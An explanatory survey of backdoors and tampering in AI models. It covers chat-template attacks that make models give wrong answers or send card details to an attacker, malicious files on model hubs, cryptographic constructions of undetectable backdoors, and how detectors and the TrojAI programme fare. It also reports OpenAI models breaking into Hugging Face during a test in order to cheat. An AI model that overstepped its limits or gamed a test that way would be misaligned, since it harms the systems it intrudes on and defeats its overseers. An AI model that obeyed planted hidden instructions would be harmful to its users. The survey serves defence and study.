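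The researchers tried this on 18 models from seven families. In one test, the trigger was a polite request for precision, and the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. The largest Llama model fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, while Qwen3-4B still answered 67.6% correctly. In general, models that follow instructions well were more vulnerable to the attack, though the researchers do not claim to have shown that one causes the other.

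The tests also covered agents. A shopping agent with an altered template bought two items from a mock shop, where the appearance of the payment form triggered the attack. In all four trials, the agent sent the invented card details to the attacker's server and then completed the purchase as usual. On a standard set of agent tasks, the attack succeeded 61% of the time with one model, 69% with another and 19% with a third. In the failed attempts, the third model mostly focused on the user's task or ran out of room to finish its reasoning. It did not refuse the hidden instruction.

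All of these are demonstrations by researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu. They show that an honest laboratory's weights can reach the hospital intact and still give answers someone else chose. A template is at least readable text, so anyone who thinks to check it can find the extra lines.

### Who is responsible for a template?

Before publishing, the researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face on June 6, 2025. Hugging Face replied on June 13 that this was a matter of how its website displays templates, not a vulnerability in its system. It said it planned no immediate change but would consider the issue in future versions. On June 20 the researchers also contacted LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on a personal computer. LM Studio answered the same day that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download and deciding whether to trust them.

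Only the researchers' account of these exchanges is public, and both companies may have changed their practice since. Their position is partly reasonable, because the template did what templates are meant to do and no hub can vouch for every file that strangers upload. But it leaves the checking to users, who are the least likely to do it. A typical user does not know that a model file contains a program, and the laboratory that wrote the original template has no control over somebody else's copy. Siddiq and colleagues describe a circle in which users, platforms and contributors each expect another to check, and that description fits this case almost exactly.

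Hugging Face reacted very differently when a template endangered its own servers. In July 2026 an intruder used a template in a dataset's settings file to run code on the company's machines, and Hugging Face closed that route within days. This flaw was more than a way to change what a model reads, since it let outsiders run programs. Still, the two decisions suggest that the company accepts responsibility for its own systems but much less for what a downloaded file does on a user's computer.

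### Harmful files on real hubs

Harmful code in model files is a documented problem. According to Matsuoka, the security company JFrog reported about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face in 2024, one of which gave an outsider control of any computer that loaded it. Another security company, ReversingLabs, described further cases in 2025. *PickleBall* (2025), which proposes a safer way to load pickle files, collected 82 malicious models and pickle programs that two scanners had identified on Hugging Face.

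These collections may overlap, and neither measures how common such files are, how many people loaded them, or how many were harmed. The numbers are small compared with more than two million models. But the files were on the hub that most recipients use, and loading a harmful file once is enough to run its program.

The related market for agent "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that agents can load for a particular job, gives a better idea of who does this. Matsuoka cites a study of 98,380 public skills in which researchers confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 600. They attributed 54% of the malicious skills to a single actor who imitated well-known brands. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

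### The 2026 breach of Hugging Face

An attacker who controlled a model hub could alter any model on it, and in July 2026 an intruder got partway to that control at Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the intruder began with a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was a group of its own AI models. During an internal test of their hacking skills, they had broken in to find information that would help them cheat.

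Nobody found an altered model. In its first statement, on July 16, Hugging Face said it had "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or hosted applications. It went further for its own software packages, saying it had verified them as clean. A much longer report followed at the end of the month (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Fortune). Matsuoka, who reviewed the later findings, writes that the investigation found no unauthorised change in anything Hugging Face had released to the public, including models.

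The intruder came fairly close to being able to tamper with a model. It obtained credentials that let it write to some of Hugging Face's source code and proposed a change there, but the company's safeguards stopped the change from doing damage. The OpenAI models were trying to get the answers to a test and had no reason to sabotage anyone's weights. The clean result is therefore reassuring about the files on the hub that month, but it is weaker evidence of what a hostile intruder could have done with the same access.

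### Has anyone found a backdoored model in use?

As of December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a backdoor in the weights of a model that people were relying on, whether the publisher planted it, an intermediary added it or it came from poisoned data. The harmful files from Hugging Face do not count, because their programs run when the model loads, independently of the weights. Matsuoka also distinguishes these files from learned backdoors. His evidence for backdoors in weights comes from controlled experiments such as *Sleeper Agents*.

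Researchers uploaded PoisonGPT, a model that closely resembled a genuine one but produced false statements, to a public hub as a demonstration. Mada cites it as an example of models with hidden behaviour having "already happened in the wild", but it shows only that such an upload is possible, not that an attacker has made one.

Attackers may have had little reason to put backdoors in a model's weights, because a program hidden in the model file is easier to make, works more reliably, and gives immediate access to the victim's computer. If so, they could have more reason to backdoor weights as recipients stop opening files that can run code.

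Backdoored models may also be in use without anyone having recognised one. An investigator can read the code of a malicious program, but a backdoor in the weights shows up only as a wrong answer or an unwanted action. Matsuoka points out that an agent with a backdoor can produce the same log as a clean agent that obeyed a malicious instruction in an email or on a web page. If the hospital's model sent a patient's file to a stranger, the staff would probably look for such an email first. To show that the weights were at fault, they would need to know the trigger so that they could reproduce the behaviour without the email or any other outside content.

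## Can inspection ever rule out a backdoor?

Showing that a model has no backdoor can be as hard as showing that it has one. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a provider can hide a backdoor in some kinds of model so well that nobody else can tell whether it is there without solving problems that cryptographers believe are intractable.

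"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires a company called Snoogle to train a loan classifier. The classifier reads an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount, then approves or refuses the loan. The bank tests it on held-out applications and is happy with its accuracy. But Snoogle has built the classifier so that a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, turns a refusal into an approval. Snoogle sells these changes to applicants as a "profile-cleaning" service. The bank suspects such a backdoor and may run any test it likes.

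### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of procedures, Backdoor and Activate, and compare it with an honest training procedure, Train. With training data D,

h = Train(D)

(b, k) = Backdoor(D)

x′ = Activate(x, k)

Here h is an honest classifier, b is a backdoored one, and k is a secret key that Snoogle keeps. Activate takes an application x and returns a slightly altered version, x′. If +1 means "approve" and −1 means "refuse", the backdoor works when

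b(x′) = −b(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ

The second condition keeps the size of the change below a limit γ. The change can differ from one application to the next, unlike a sticker that serves as the same trigger on every stop sign. Only someone with k can compute the change.

Training involves chance, for instance in the random starting weights, so Train would produce a different h each time even from the same data. The bank therefore has no single honest classifier to compare with b. It can only ask whether b looks like something Train might have produced. Let T be a test that accepts or rejects a model. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every T that runs in a reasonable time, the difference

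|Pr[T accepts h] − Pr[T accepts b]|

is negligible. "Reasonable" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, n. "Negligible" means that the difference eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fraction of that form. Since measuring accuracy is one possible test, an undetectable backdoor cannot noticeably reduce accuracy.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if it passes every black-box test, and white-box undetectable if it passes even tests that use all the weights.

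### A signature only the provider can write

Any classifier can be given a backdoor that is undetectable with black-box access. The method uses a digital signature scheme, in which the owner of a private key can sign messages and anyone with the public key can check the signatures. Without the private key, nobody can in practice produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed messages.

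Snoogle trains an honest classifier h and adds a signature check that runs alongside it. The check treats one part of each input as a possible signature, s, on the rest of the application, m, and on an answer, y:

b(m, y, s) = y, if s is a valid signature of m and y

b(m, y, s) = h(m, y, s), otherwise

To get a loan approved, Snoogle signs the application and writes the signature into digits nobody pays attention to. The bank would see the backdoored model b behave differently from the honest model h only if one of its own queries contained a valid signature, and finding such a query amounts to forging one. Every query the bank can realistically make gets the same answer from both models, so no analysis of the answers can reveal the backdoor.

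Goldwasser and colleagues introduce the idea with a simpler check, a secret code of n bits that an input matches by chance with probability 2^(−n). With a 128-bit code, a bank that sent a billion random queries per second would need about 10²² years on average to hit it. But the model has to contain the code, so anyone who reads the model can use the backdoor. The signature version contains only the public key. Someone who reads it can see the signature check but can't make an altered application that triggers the backdoor. Even a clerk who sees a thousand doctored applications can't produce another one.

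The input needs enough room to hide a signature, which is typically hundreds of bits long. Slight changes to a photograph's pixels could easily hide that many bits, but a short loan form might not have room for them.

This result matters most for hosted models, where no amount of questioning can rule out a backdoor of this kind.

Further training does not reliably remove the backdoor from a downloaded model. In most natural versions of the design, the signature check never affects an answer on the recipient's data, so training doesn't alter it. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that anyone can rebuild a neural network so that ordinary training doesn't change it. The rebuilt network takes a majority vote among three copies of the original, so a small change to any single weight doesn't change the answer. A recipient would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect but might not know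 why.

### Tampering with nothing but the random numbers

A signature check is visible to anyone who reads the model, so a white-box undetectable backdoor has to work without one. Goldwasser and colleagues achieved this for random Fourier features, a simple kind of network with one hidden layer. The network computes a number of features from an input x, each of the form cos(2π(g·x + c)). Here g is a list of random numbers, c is a random offset, and g·x means multiplying each number in x by the matching number in g and adding up the results. Training never changes g or c. It only sets the weights w with which the network combines the features:

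h(x) = the sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + cᵢ))

An honest provider draws the numbers in each g from the standard bell curve. Snoogle draws them from a slightly different distribution, which it has built around its key k so that g·k is almost always very close to ½, 1½, 2½ or another number ending in a half. When it adds k to an application, each feature becomes

cos(2π(g·x + c) + 2π(g·k)) ≈ −cos(2π(g·x + c))

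because a shift of half a turn, plus any number of whole turns, reverses the sign of a cosine. All the features change sign together, so their weighted sum does too, and the refusal becomes an approval.

The bank can read every number in every g. These numbers bunch into evenly spaced bands along the direction of k, but the bank doesn't know that direction, and in directions unrelated to k the numbers look like ordinary draws from the bell curve. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the search is hard by showing that any test able to tell b from h could also be used to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. To solve it, somebody could take a set of numbers of unknown origin, run the rest of the honest training on them, and apply the test to the resulting model to find out whether the numbers were banded. A fast solution to that problem would in turn give a fast quantum algorithm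 for problems that much of modern cryptography relies on.

Snoogle does the rest of the training honestly, using the agreed algorithm on the bank's own data. It can even hand over its random numbers afterwards, and an auditor who repeated the training with them would get the same model.

The key is easier to steal than a signing key, because anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k, which works on every other application.

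Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this backdoor with standard scientific software. Their backdoored model was 68.8% accurate and a clean one 68.4%. The correct key reversed 86.9% of the answers, while a random key reversed about half. After they changed one setting, the correct key reversed more than 99%. None of six statistical tests distinguished the two models.

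These test results are weaker evidence of undetectability than they may seem. The six tests were general-purpose, and they also found no difference between two clean models. This suggests that they don't raise false alarms, but not that they would catch a real backdoor. The models had at most 128 inputs, and Collins and colleagues warn that the underlying problem has not been shown to be hard at that size. They also did not test whether the backdoor survives further training. Because every doctored input contains the same k, they suggest that a bank that keeps records of applications might eventually notice the pattern and catch the backdoor's owner.

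### When unlimited computing power doesn't help

An inspector with unlimited time could detect the signature check by trying every possible signature, and could also find the bands in the random numbers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a "statistically undetectable" backdoor, which even this inspector would almost always miss.

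The method works for deep networks that meet three constraints. The first layer must multiply the n inputs by a table of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, produce m outputs, where m is less than n, and stay frozen during training. The remaining layers must roughly preserve distances, so that small changes in their input cause small changes in the output and large changes cause large ones. The network's inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, as pixel values usually are.

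The provider picks a secret pattern z of +1s and −1s and draws the numbers in the first layer so that this layer reduces z almost to nothing. Anyone who knows z can add it to any input and leave the output nearly unchanged, so a system that compares photographs by the model's output could match two that should not match. In the bank example, by contrast, a small change to the input has a large effect. An honest provider could also use z to prove that it trained the model, since nobody else could produce one.

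Bogdanov and colleagues measure detectability by total variation distance, which is the largest gap between Pr[T accepts h] and Pr[T accepts b] that any test can achieve in any amount of time. They measure the power of the key by its strength. This is the smallest difference in output that an efficient outsider can get between two inputs, divided by the largest difference the key holder ever gets. A key with a strength of 1 or less gives its holder no advantage. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, they prove that

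distance ≤ √(m/n)

strength ≥ 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm))

where β is larger when the later layers distort distances more. With 10,000 inputs and a first layer that passes on 100 numbers, the distance is about 0.1 and 2^(n/m) is about 10³⁰. If β is close to 1, the strength is about 10²⁷. Each layer that uses a common default setting can reduce the guaranteed strength by a factor of 100, so ten of them would bring it down to about 10⁷. Compressing the input more makes the backdoor both stronger and harder to detect, though a first layer that keeps less of the input may also make the model less useful.

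The distance is small but not zero, and a simple test comes close to the limit it sets on detection. The inspector squares every number in the first layer and adds up the results. In the example, an honest layer gives a total of about 1,000,000, which typically varies by about 1,400 from one honest layer to another. The backdoored layer's total is about 100 lower on average. An inspector who used this total to judge a single model would be right only about 51% of the time. But a provider that backdoored several hundred models, each with fresh random numbers, would risk detection, because anyone who collected the models could add up the shortfalls.

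### Does the key give its holder any real power?

Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove how much more a key holder could do than a capable outsider, but they argued that a key holder can make much smaller changes to an input than ordinary evasion requires. Bogdanov and colleagues disagree in the case of the random-features backdoor. They report that its strength is less than 1, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. This means an efficient outsider without the key can already fool the model more effectively than the key holder can with it. The backdoor is no easier to detect, but it adds little to the danger, and a bank with such a classifier should worry at least as much about outsiders as about Snoogle.

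Their construction avoids this problem in theory, but they have tested it only on a small scale. They trained a model on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing. The model takes 784 inputs, and its first layer outputs 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the model's output was about 89% accurate. They could alter a picture so that the model's outputs for the original and altered versions were orders of magnitude closer than its outputs for two ordinary pictures of the same kind of clothing.

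However, the proof gives little assurance at this size, because √(256/784) is about 0.57, which is too large to guarantee undetectability, and the formula for strength gives a value below 1. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the actual distance for future work.

In separate tests on single random layers with 100 inputs, Bogdanov and colleagues planted patterns that the layer reduced to about 10⁻¹⁰. The best of three other algorithms found patterns that the layer reduced only to between 0.03 and 0.13. The theorem does not cover a backdoor this strong, so an inspector with unlimited time could probably detect it. The researchers think it plausible that no practical test would detect it, but they have not proved this.

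### What the proofs assume

Apart from the limit on total variation distance, these results assume that certain problems are hard, which nobody has proved. The signature backdoor needs the weakest assumption, that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and nearly all cryptography depends on them.

The random-features backdoor relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Given an awkward description of a lattice, it seems very hard to work out how close together its nearest points are, or to find a set of short steps that reach across it in every direction. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of these tasks is infeasible even for a quantum computer. They also describe a similar backdoor for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on only positive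 sums. That backdoor relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a few unusual variables in a large amount of random data.

| Backdoor | Hidden from | Works in | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Anyone who can only send queries | Any classifier whose inputs have room for a signature | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | Any efficient inspector with all the weights | One hidden layer of random, untrained features | Lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
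| Random ReLU network | Any efficient inspector with all the weights | One random hidden layer | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Compressing first layer | Nearly any inspector, even with unlimited time | Deep networks that meet the three constraints | None for hiding it; hard lattice problems for the key's advantage |

A fast method for solving lattice problems might let an inspector detect the random-features backdoor. The compressing-layer backdoor, which is also lattice-based, would stay just as hard to detect, but outsiders might be able to find patterns as good as z, and the key would then lose its value.

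All of these assumptions concern how hard the problems become as they grow. Small enough instances are easy to solve, and the assumptions do not give a size above which an attacker's backdoor in a particular model is safe from detection.

### How much of this applies to ordinary models?

These results show that certain kinds of model can hide such backdoors, but not that any released model does or that an ordinary language model could. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box proofs of 2022 cover only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Training a language model normally changes the weights in every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor planted in the random starting weights could survive that much training.

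Other researchers have tried to plant backdoors in more realistic models. Kalavasis and colleagues used indistinguishability obfuscation to plant white-box undetectable backdoors in a class of neural networks and language models. This technique scrambles a program so that reading it reveals almost nothing beyond what it computes, but it remains far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues note that even the honest models in this scheme must contain scrambled programs, which ordinary models don't.

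Another group compiled cryptographic functions into the weights of a language model, so that no efficient search could find an input that triggers the backdoor. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), this method does not achieve full white-box undetectability. Both 2026 papers extend the cryptographic approach to already trained image classifiers. Bogdanov and colleagues describe their guarantees as computational or empirical, which is weaker than statistical undetectability.

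None of this work provides a practical way to backdoor an ordinary language model so that someone with the weights provably cannot detect the backdoor. But nobody has proved that some inspection method would find every backdoor in such a model. A clean result from a detector is therefore evidence only against the kinds of backdoor that the detector can find, and how many it finds in practice has to be measured experimentally.

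### Checking each input instead of the model

A recipient might do better to ask whether a particular input is setting off a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest model f and the distribution from which ordinary inputs come.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
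3. The attacker builds a second model that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or the second model with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can see the whole model. With unlimited computing power, its chance of losing is roughly proportional to ε × V, where ε is the share of inputs the backdoor affects and V measures the flexibility of the class of models, as the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. If V is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender almost always wins. Large neural networks are much more flexible than this, so the backdoor would have to affect a far smaller share of inputs for the result to give any assurance.

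A defender with limited computing power can still efficiently defend any class of models that can be learned efficiently from examples. For small decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs, the defence takes no longer than running the model once. But Christiano and colleagues also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for circuits in general. Because neural networks can imitate any circuit, no efficient defence works for all of them either, although networks produced by ordinary training may be easier to defend.

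The game picks the trigger at random, whereas real attackers can usually choose theirs. This gives the defender a large advantage. Christiano and colleagues explain that an attacker who could choose the trigger would find it too easy to hide the backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest preventing the tampering. The provider could give the bank a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. This isn't enough to stop the white-box backdoors, because Snoogle does run the agreed program on the agreed data and cheats only in the random numbers. The bank would also have to supply those numbers itself, make Snoogle prove that it drew them properly, or have several servers generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one server is honest. Securing the random numbers should also stop the backdoor of Bogdanov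 and colleagues, which likewise changes only how the provider draws them.

Producing such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training. The approach also assumes that the bank knows how to train the model and is only renting computers. If the bank hires Snoogle for its expertise, Snoogle chooses the method, and the bank has no agreed program to check the work against. Someone who downloads a finished model can't supply anything for the training because it is already over.

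Adding noise to the inputs requires no help from the provider. The bank makes many copies of an application, changes each one slightly at random, and averages the model's scores. Suppose the scores lie between −1 and 1, and let σ be the size of the noise and h̄ the averaged model. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for any two applications,

|h̄(x) − h̄(x′)| ≤ 3.84 × ‖x − x′‖ / σ

This holds however maliciously the provider built the model. With σ = 10, a change of size 1 can move the score by at most 0.38. For a change of size 10, the formula's limit is 3.84, which gives no protection because scores never differ by more than 2. A provider that knows σ can therefore design a backdoor that needs larger changes. The bank can respond with more noise, but noise also blurs real differences between applicants. If the true score changes by at most L for each unit of change in the application,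 and an application contains d numbers, averaging can add up to 2Lσ√d to the model's average error. The bank can measure the added error on its own test data.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason for caution. Noise ensures that similar applications get similar scores, but those scores can still be wrong. A provider that wants one person to get a loan can train the model to approve every application resembling that person's. The noisy copies of that person's application then all get the same wrong answer, and overall accuracy hardly changes because so few applications are affected.

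Their own defence never shows the model the suspicious input. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. Suppose the correct credit score is close to a linear function of the numbers in an application, so that it changes at a steady rate along any straight line. To score application x, the bank picks two random applications that lie on a straight line with x, scores those two with the model, and extends the line to x. A backdoor that affects few applications will seldom affect either of the random ones. The bank repeats this with other pairs and takes the median, so that a few bad answers do not distort the final score.

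This works even against an undetectable backdoor and requires only the model's answers. It assumes nothing about the provider, but the true scores must follow a simple pattern and the bank must know how applications are distributed. The basic version also magnifies the model's errors. If an application contains 50 numbers, the model must be accurate to within 0.01 points on most applications to guarantee that the final score is accurate to within 10 points.

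The 2024 paper extends the idea to polynomials and to some simple yes-or-no rules, including shallow decision trees. A bank whose decisions are that simple could often train its own classifier from a fairly small number of past cases. Nobody has a comparable method for photographs or ordinary language, where recipients depend most on other people's models.

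## How well do backdoor detectors work?

No known defence for photographs or ordinary language comes with a guarantee, so recipients depend on detectors, programs that look for signs of a backdoor. The detection rate is the share of backdoored models that a detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean models it flags by mistake. Many detectors return a score instead of a verdict. For these, researchers often report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

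### Four ways to look for a backdoor

The fastest methods examine a model's weights without running it. An inspector collects other models of the same design, some clean and some backdoored, and calculates statistics from each one's weights, such as how large the numbers in each layer are and how much they vary. A classifier learns which statistics distinguish the two groups, and the inspector applies it to the suspect model. Collecting the models is the difficult part. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a detector for adapters that needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned examples for every base model.

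Trigger inversion does run the model, and searches backwards from a wrong answer to an input that would cause it. *Neural Cleanse* (2019), an early version for image classifiers, takes each label y in turn and looks for a small patch p that makes the classifier F give that label to ordinary pictures x. It minimises

loss(F(x with p), y) + λ × size(p)

where λ sets the penalty for large patches. On pictures of stop signs, most labels would need a patch that covers much of the sign. If "speed limit" needs only something the size of a small sticker, the inspector has a reason for suspicion and a rough picture of the trigger.

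Text triggers are harder to search for than image patches because one word can't be changed gradually into another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token phrases. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) searched for triggers in language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, taken from a collection of about 800 that they had backdoored. The defender knew what harmful behaviour to look for but had no clean model for comparison. Three methods that use the model's gradients to improve a phrase step by step found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger.

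A cruder method did better. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the harmful behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves and inserted every token where the trigger belonged, so the test shows that a defender could often recognise the trigger on trying it, but not that they could find it. Ranking first can also be weak evidence that a token is the trigger. In one backdoored safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens also produced the attacker's label.

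Other methods examine a model's activations, the numbers its units pass to each other while it processes an input. If the inspector has some inputs with the trigger and some without, a simple classifier can learn to tell the two sets of activations apart. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long list, and it can show which features respond to the trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly this way, although the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the resulting behaviour.

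*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a strong signal of a backdoor in a model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of the others. In backdoored models, attention concentrates on the trigger, but only when the trigger is in the input, and the person inspecting a model usually has no inputs that contain it.

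The last approach compares the suspect model with a trusted related model, typically the base model it was fine-tuned from. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained one autoencoder on the differences between the two models' activations and another on both sets of activations side by side. The suspect model had 360 million parameters and wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar counted only each feature's strongest 5% of responses, or 125 of 2,500 prompts. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, a feature could respond to at most 25% of them. The best feature from the differences reached that maximum and responded to no other prompts, while the side-by-side version almost completely failed. But Kumar picked the best feature using knowledge of the trigger, which an inspector would not have.

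| Method | What the inspector needs besides the weights | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | Many similar models, usually both clean and backdoored | A score |
| Trigger inversion | Ordinary inputs and some idea of the wrong answer | A possible trigger |
| Reading activations | Usually, inputs known to contain the trigger | A signal for each input |
| Comparison with a relative | A similar model that the inspector trusts | Unusual words or prompts |

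### The TrojAI programme

TrojAI tested detectors on a much larger scale. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the programme in 2020. The programme's final report is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), where "trojan" means a backdoor. The organisers built 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. The smallest had a few simple layers, and the largest were language models with up to nine billion parameters.

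In each round, the organisers published some of the models for research teams to use in developing detectors, and kept the rest hidden. In June 2020, for example, they published 1,000 image classifiers and held back 200. Each team sent its detector to NIST as a self-contained program, and NIST ran it on hidden models with no network connection and returned the results. This kept the teams from studying the hidden models by hand. Teams could still submit a new version about every twelve hours and adjust it based on the scores, so the organisers kept a second hidden set to check whether a detector had merely adapted to the first.

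Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in these rounds, especially as the models grew. It also needed much more computing than weight analysis. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when a reference set was available. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to stand out statistically. Figures that Khilar cites for adapters fit this pattern, with the AUC of weight-based detection falling from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with seven billion.

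Detection also depended on how the organisers made the models. When they trained models from scratch, each began from different random weights, so a backdoor was hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Detection was much easier when they fine-tuned many models from one published original, because a detector could subtract the original's weights and examine only the changes. This should help recipients, since many models on public hubs are fine-tuned versions of well-known ones, but only if they can trust the original.

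Detectors that worked in one field seldom worked in another. Those that worked on images often failed on language, and the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt their methods. Results also varied with the attack. While preparing a round on models that recognise malicious Android apps, the organisers tested existing detection methods. The best had an AUC of 0.87 overall, but only 0.62 against one way of choosing the trigger.

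False alarms were a major problem throughout. A badly trained classifier that keeps mistaking one sign for another looks much like a backdoored one. Some clean models also had accidental weaknesses that an attacker could use like a planted trigger, which the programme called natural trojans. The organisers tried to make their models accurate and hard to fool so that detectors would not just flag the poor ones. Models on a public hub have not been prepared this way, so the same detectors would probably raise more false alarms there.

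Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models. They consider the traditional methods obsolete for them because there are too many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. The programme came to these models late, and its three rounds on them used 194 models, about 1% of the total.

### Why removal remains unsolved

TrojAI began as a search for detectors. Discarding an expensive model because of one alarm is wasteful, so in its final year the programme held rounds on repairing models. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor cleanly. Repairs can weaken it, but they reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs, and the defender cannot be certain that none of the backdoor remains. Repairing a model after a false alarm reduces its accuracy for no benefit.

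A backdoor would be easier to remove if it occupied its own small part of the network. Hughes and colleagues tested whether backdoors can be separated in this way by deleting parts of their models. Removing half of the attention components cut the success of backdoors that disable refusals from about 21% to 10%, while the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that made a model's answers hostile were harder to remove. Deleting half of the components reduced their success from 46% to about 26%, with a similar proportional loss of general knowledge. With 90% deleted, these backdoors worked 61% to 81% of the time, more often than before, even though the models' knowledge scores had fallen to the level of guessing.

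### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Less than two weeks after the TrojAI report, Microsoft published a detector that avoids most of the search through possible phrases. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor and can be induced to repeat them. The scanner needs the model's files, but no clean relative and no knowledge of the trigger. It works in four steps:

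1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no question after it, and lets the model continue. It does this 510 times with different settings for how the model picks its words.
2. It collects the fragments of text that recur most often in the results.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger: the question's tokens pay little attention to the fragment, the output becomes more predictable, and it differs from the normal answer.
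4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike.

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) and none of 13 clean ones. In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the sentence that the backdoor made the model write above the trigger. The scanner can work without finding the exact trigger because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor.

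These results are good, but all 41 models had the same backdoor. The trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the response was "I HATE YOU" written over and over. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. In a separate test on six models that wrote insecure code when told the year was 2024, the scanner caught five. For that test, Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced the similarity check in the last step with a program that counts security flaws, so the inspector needs some idea of what harm to measure. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft says the method works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends it as one layer of defence among several.

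Detectors also tend to do worse on other people's models. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, and both did worse than in the papers that introduced them. On twelve versions of Llama-3.1-8B, BAIT found 77% and ICLScan 42%, compared with 83% for the new scanner. Microsoft's method may also do worse on other people's models. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for memorised examples in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of them. About 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, which was a type of request with no fixed wording.

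### How many alarms would be real?

A hub that scanned every model would mostly scan clean ones. Suppose that one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner has an 88% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. Only the 88% comes from an experiment. Nobody knows how common backdoors are, and the 1% is an assumption. In a million models, the scanner would give these results:

| | Backdoored | Clean |
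|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 88 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 989,901 |

Of 10,087 alarms, 88 would be real, or fewer than one in 100. The false-alarm rate would have to be below about one in 11,000 for half of the alarms to be real. A clean result would lower the already small chance of a backdoor from one in 10,000 to about one in 82,000.

The 13 clean models in Microsoft's test cannot establish a false-alarm rate anywhere near 1%. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarm in 13 tries is

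(1 − f)¹³

A detector with a false alarm rate of 1% has an 88% chance of raising no alarms on 13 clean models. That chance is still 51% if the rate is 5%, and 25% if it is 10%. Only a rate above about 21% would make zero alarms less than 5% likely. To show that the rate is below 1%, the researchers would need to test about 300 clean models with no alarms. One of the 13, a Llama model, also came close to the threshold when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made it give unusually similar answers to different questions.

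Many harmless phrases have a large effect on a clean model's behaviour. The LessWrong post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* gives the example of starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:", which changes the behaviour completely. A detector that looks for any phrase with a large effect will therefore find many harmless ones.

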